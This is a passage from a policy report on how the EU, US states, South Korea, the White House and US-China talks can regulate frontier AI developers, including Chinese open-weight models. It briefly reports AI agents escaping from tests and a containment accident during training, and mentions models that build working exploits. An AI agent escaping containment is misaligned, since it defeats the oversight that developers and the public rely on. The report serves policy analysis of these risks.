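The European Commission can enforce the Act in steps, first asking a company for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* in the Commission's online edition of the Act allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. *Article 93* in the same edition then allows it to request that the company reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for inadequate safety measures can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

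The Commission sent its first requests within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of advanced models about safety, security and independent evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

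Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. It is unclear whether the Commission asked the Chinese companies about safety or only about training data. If it asked about safety, this would be the first time a foreign regulator has required Chinese developers to explain how they manage severe risks.

After the incidents in which agents escaped from tests, a Commission spokesman warned on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could be especially useful where companies disclose little.

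### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance, with less paperwork. A company that refuses has the same legal duties but must justify its own way of meeting them. The table is based on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Commission keeps up to date.

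| Developer | Position on the code |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, IBM | Signed in full |
| Mistral | Signed in full |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Refused |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai | Not among the signatories |
| Nvidia, G42, Naver, Samsung | Not among the signatories |

Mistral has published no safety framework, but by signing, it agreed to give one to the AI Office if it has a model with systemic risk. The public can't check whether such a document would have stopped the release of Mistral Large 4.

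Meta, by contrast, has published a framework but refused to sign the code, saying it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The two cases show that signing the code is a poor guide to how much a company has told the public.

### A Chinese model already on download sites

If the Commission became worried about GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that can build working exploits, it would first have to establish that the model has systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if Z.ai used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. If Z.ai used fewer, the Commission would have to designate the model, and Z.ai could object that GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models. The Commission could reply that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview.

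The Commission could then ask Z.ai which dangers it had tested for. The Commission could also download the weights and run its own tests, so Z.ai could not block an evaluation by refusing access.

If the results were bad, the AI Office could open a "structured dialogue" with Z.ai under the Act. Z.ai might offer to test its next model with the refusals removed, and to withhold the weights if the model exceeded a certain level. The Commission can make such an offer legally binding. That is probably the best result available, because Z.ai has never voluntarily published a firm promise to stop.

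If Z.ai refused to cooperate, the Commission could request that it withdraw the model and could impose a fine. Z.ai could take down its official copy and stop serving European customers, but it could not recall the copies people already had. Article 93 covers the companies that provide models, so the Commission could not use it to order a download site to remove other people's copies.

Collecting the fine could also be difficult if Z.ai had few assets in Europe. The EU's leverage depends on how much a company wants European customers, so it is stronger over a developer that earns money from businesses in Germany and France than over one that publishes weights mainly for prestige. In either case, the Act can do more about the developer's next model than about the one people have already downloaded.

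### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, the developer must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting critical safety incidents.

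New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 also sorts developers by computation and revenue.

| Law | Computation that triggers safety duties | Revenue condition | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup>, or designation | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
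| California's SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million for the full duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10<sup>26</sup> | None | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The difference between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> matters especially for Chinese developers. No Chinese model released by October 2026 had reached 10<sup>26</sup>, so the California law probably doesn't cover DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot or Alibaba, unless they have begun training something much larger. This is true of Alibaba even though its revenue is many times the law's threshold. Mistral's revenue is probably below that threshold, whatever the size of its latest model.

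Followers usually need less computation than the leaders did to reach the same ability, so a computation threshold can also miss their dangerous models. The EU can correct for this by designating a model that falls below the threshold, but the two American laws have no such provision.

The state laws matter most for xAI, which probably meets both of California's thresholds. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework. But California lets each company choose its own capability thresholds, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law.

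### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 and also covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. Developers of models above the computation threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to accidents.

Naver's models are probably well below that level, and Samsung's small on-device models are even further below it. The Act therefore does not force Naver to add the capability thresholds or security measures that METR found missing from its framework. Both companies must still tell customers when a product uses generative AI and label its output, which helps against deception but not against cyberattacks or weapons.

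Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum fine would hardly matter to any of these companies, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Seoul commitments still require more of Naver and Samsung on severe risks than Korean law does.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

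These would improve on the existing frameworks of some signatories, including Meta and xAI. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, so the accord brought in no company without existing commitments. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and every Chinese developer did not sign. An American president has little to offer a Chinese company in return for a voluntary signature, and the company might find signing awkward.

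### Testing without the developer's consent

When a company publishes a model's weights, government institutes can test the model on their own computers without the company's permission. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have done this with Chinese models, and private companies such as Irregular can do it too.

Neither institute can stop a release, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on schedule after their joint tests. A test can still change what other people do:

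- Defenders learn which attacks to prepare for, and how soon.
- Buyers can avoid the model. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the United States has preferred procurement bans and technical defences to a general ban, and a published test gives such decisions a better basis than the developer's nationality.
- Regulators can act on the findings. A warning from the EU's scientific panel can lead the Commission to designate a model, and the panel could draw on British or American results.
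- The developer may be more careful next time. Moonshot limited the cyber functions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the draft Chinese export ban is at least as likely a reason.

The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its tests would have more force because the Commission can order an evaluation and then request a model's withdrawal.

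All such tests cover only the model, but the worst accident of 2026 happened during a company's internal work. Nobody can learn from published weights how well Z.ai contains its agents during training. The Commission may eventually be able to look further, since draft procedural rules would let it inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

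### Download sites, cloud providers and chips

A download site can remove a model or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. Hugging Face is the most important such site, and a single decision there would affect more people than most fines would. It is evidently permissive, since it hosts thousands of models whose safeguards someone has removed. If it became stricter, determined users could turn to other sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope, or share files directly. Removal would mainly stop casual users, and it would work best in the first hours after a release.

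Regulators can also reach a developer's own service through app stores. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from Korean app stores for more than two months, but Koreans could still download DeepSeek's weights.

Companies that rent out computing power can monitor customers who run an open model, and they can also limit who trains the next one. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on access to computing power for training. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that American suppliers will need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences, because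 the department sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted.

The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. It could lengthen the capability lag and give defenders more time. However, it treats Chinese developers the same whether or not they test their models carefully. Publishing a safety framework doesn't get a company access to more chips, so the rule gives it no reason to write one. An exception for developers that accept outside testing would create such a reason, but Washington would then be helping a competitor catch up.

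The leading developers also control access to their own services. Zhou reports that editing the history of a conversation with Claude had helped users extract the model's reasoning for distillation, and that Anthropic stopped allowing such edits in October. The restriction may slow followers that rely on distillation, and it also protects Anthropic's business.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

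Most Chinese developers will take their own government more seriously than any of these foreign authorities. The Chinese and US governments both attend United Nations meetings on AI, but they have only one standing forum for discussing AI risks directly with each other.

Trump and Xi agreed to start the dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). After a second summit in September, the White House announced that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's account also mentions a channel for the two countries to warn each other about incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

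The incident channel could affect Chinese developers indirectly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought an agent that broke into computers in either country would likely qualify. If China adopted such a reporting rule, Alibaba or DeepSeek would have to tell officials about the kind of accident that mainly outsiders have revealed so far.

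In November, Bessent described a wider agenda. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is close to what a safety framework covers, but exchanging methods is much easier than agreeing on which results should stop a release. By late November, the governments had announced no shared thresholds.

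The clearest agreement so far between the United States and China is about military use of AI and does not cover companies. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

Rivalry between the two countries also threatens the dialogue. China's foreign ministry said the new chip rule violated earlier understandings and promised countermeasures. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

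Bessent's original aim also conflicts with China's support for open release, because a government can't keep a dangerous model from criminals and terrorists if it lets a company publish the weights. China's draft ban on exporting some attack tools suggests that Beijing accepts this for at least part of the problem. On 20 November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His remedy was for American laboratories to keep their lead, which would do nothing about the models already in use.

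Cyber testing would be a practical place to begin, because CAICT and CAISI have both tested Z.ai's open models. The two bodies could compare methods on weights anyone can download, without either country revealing secrets. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
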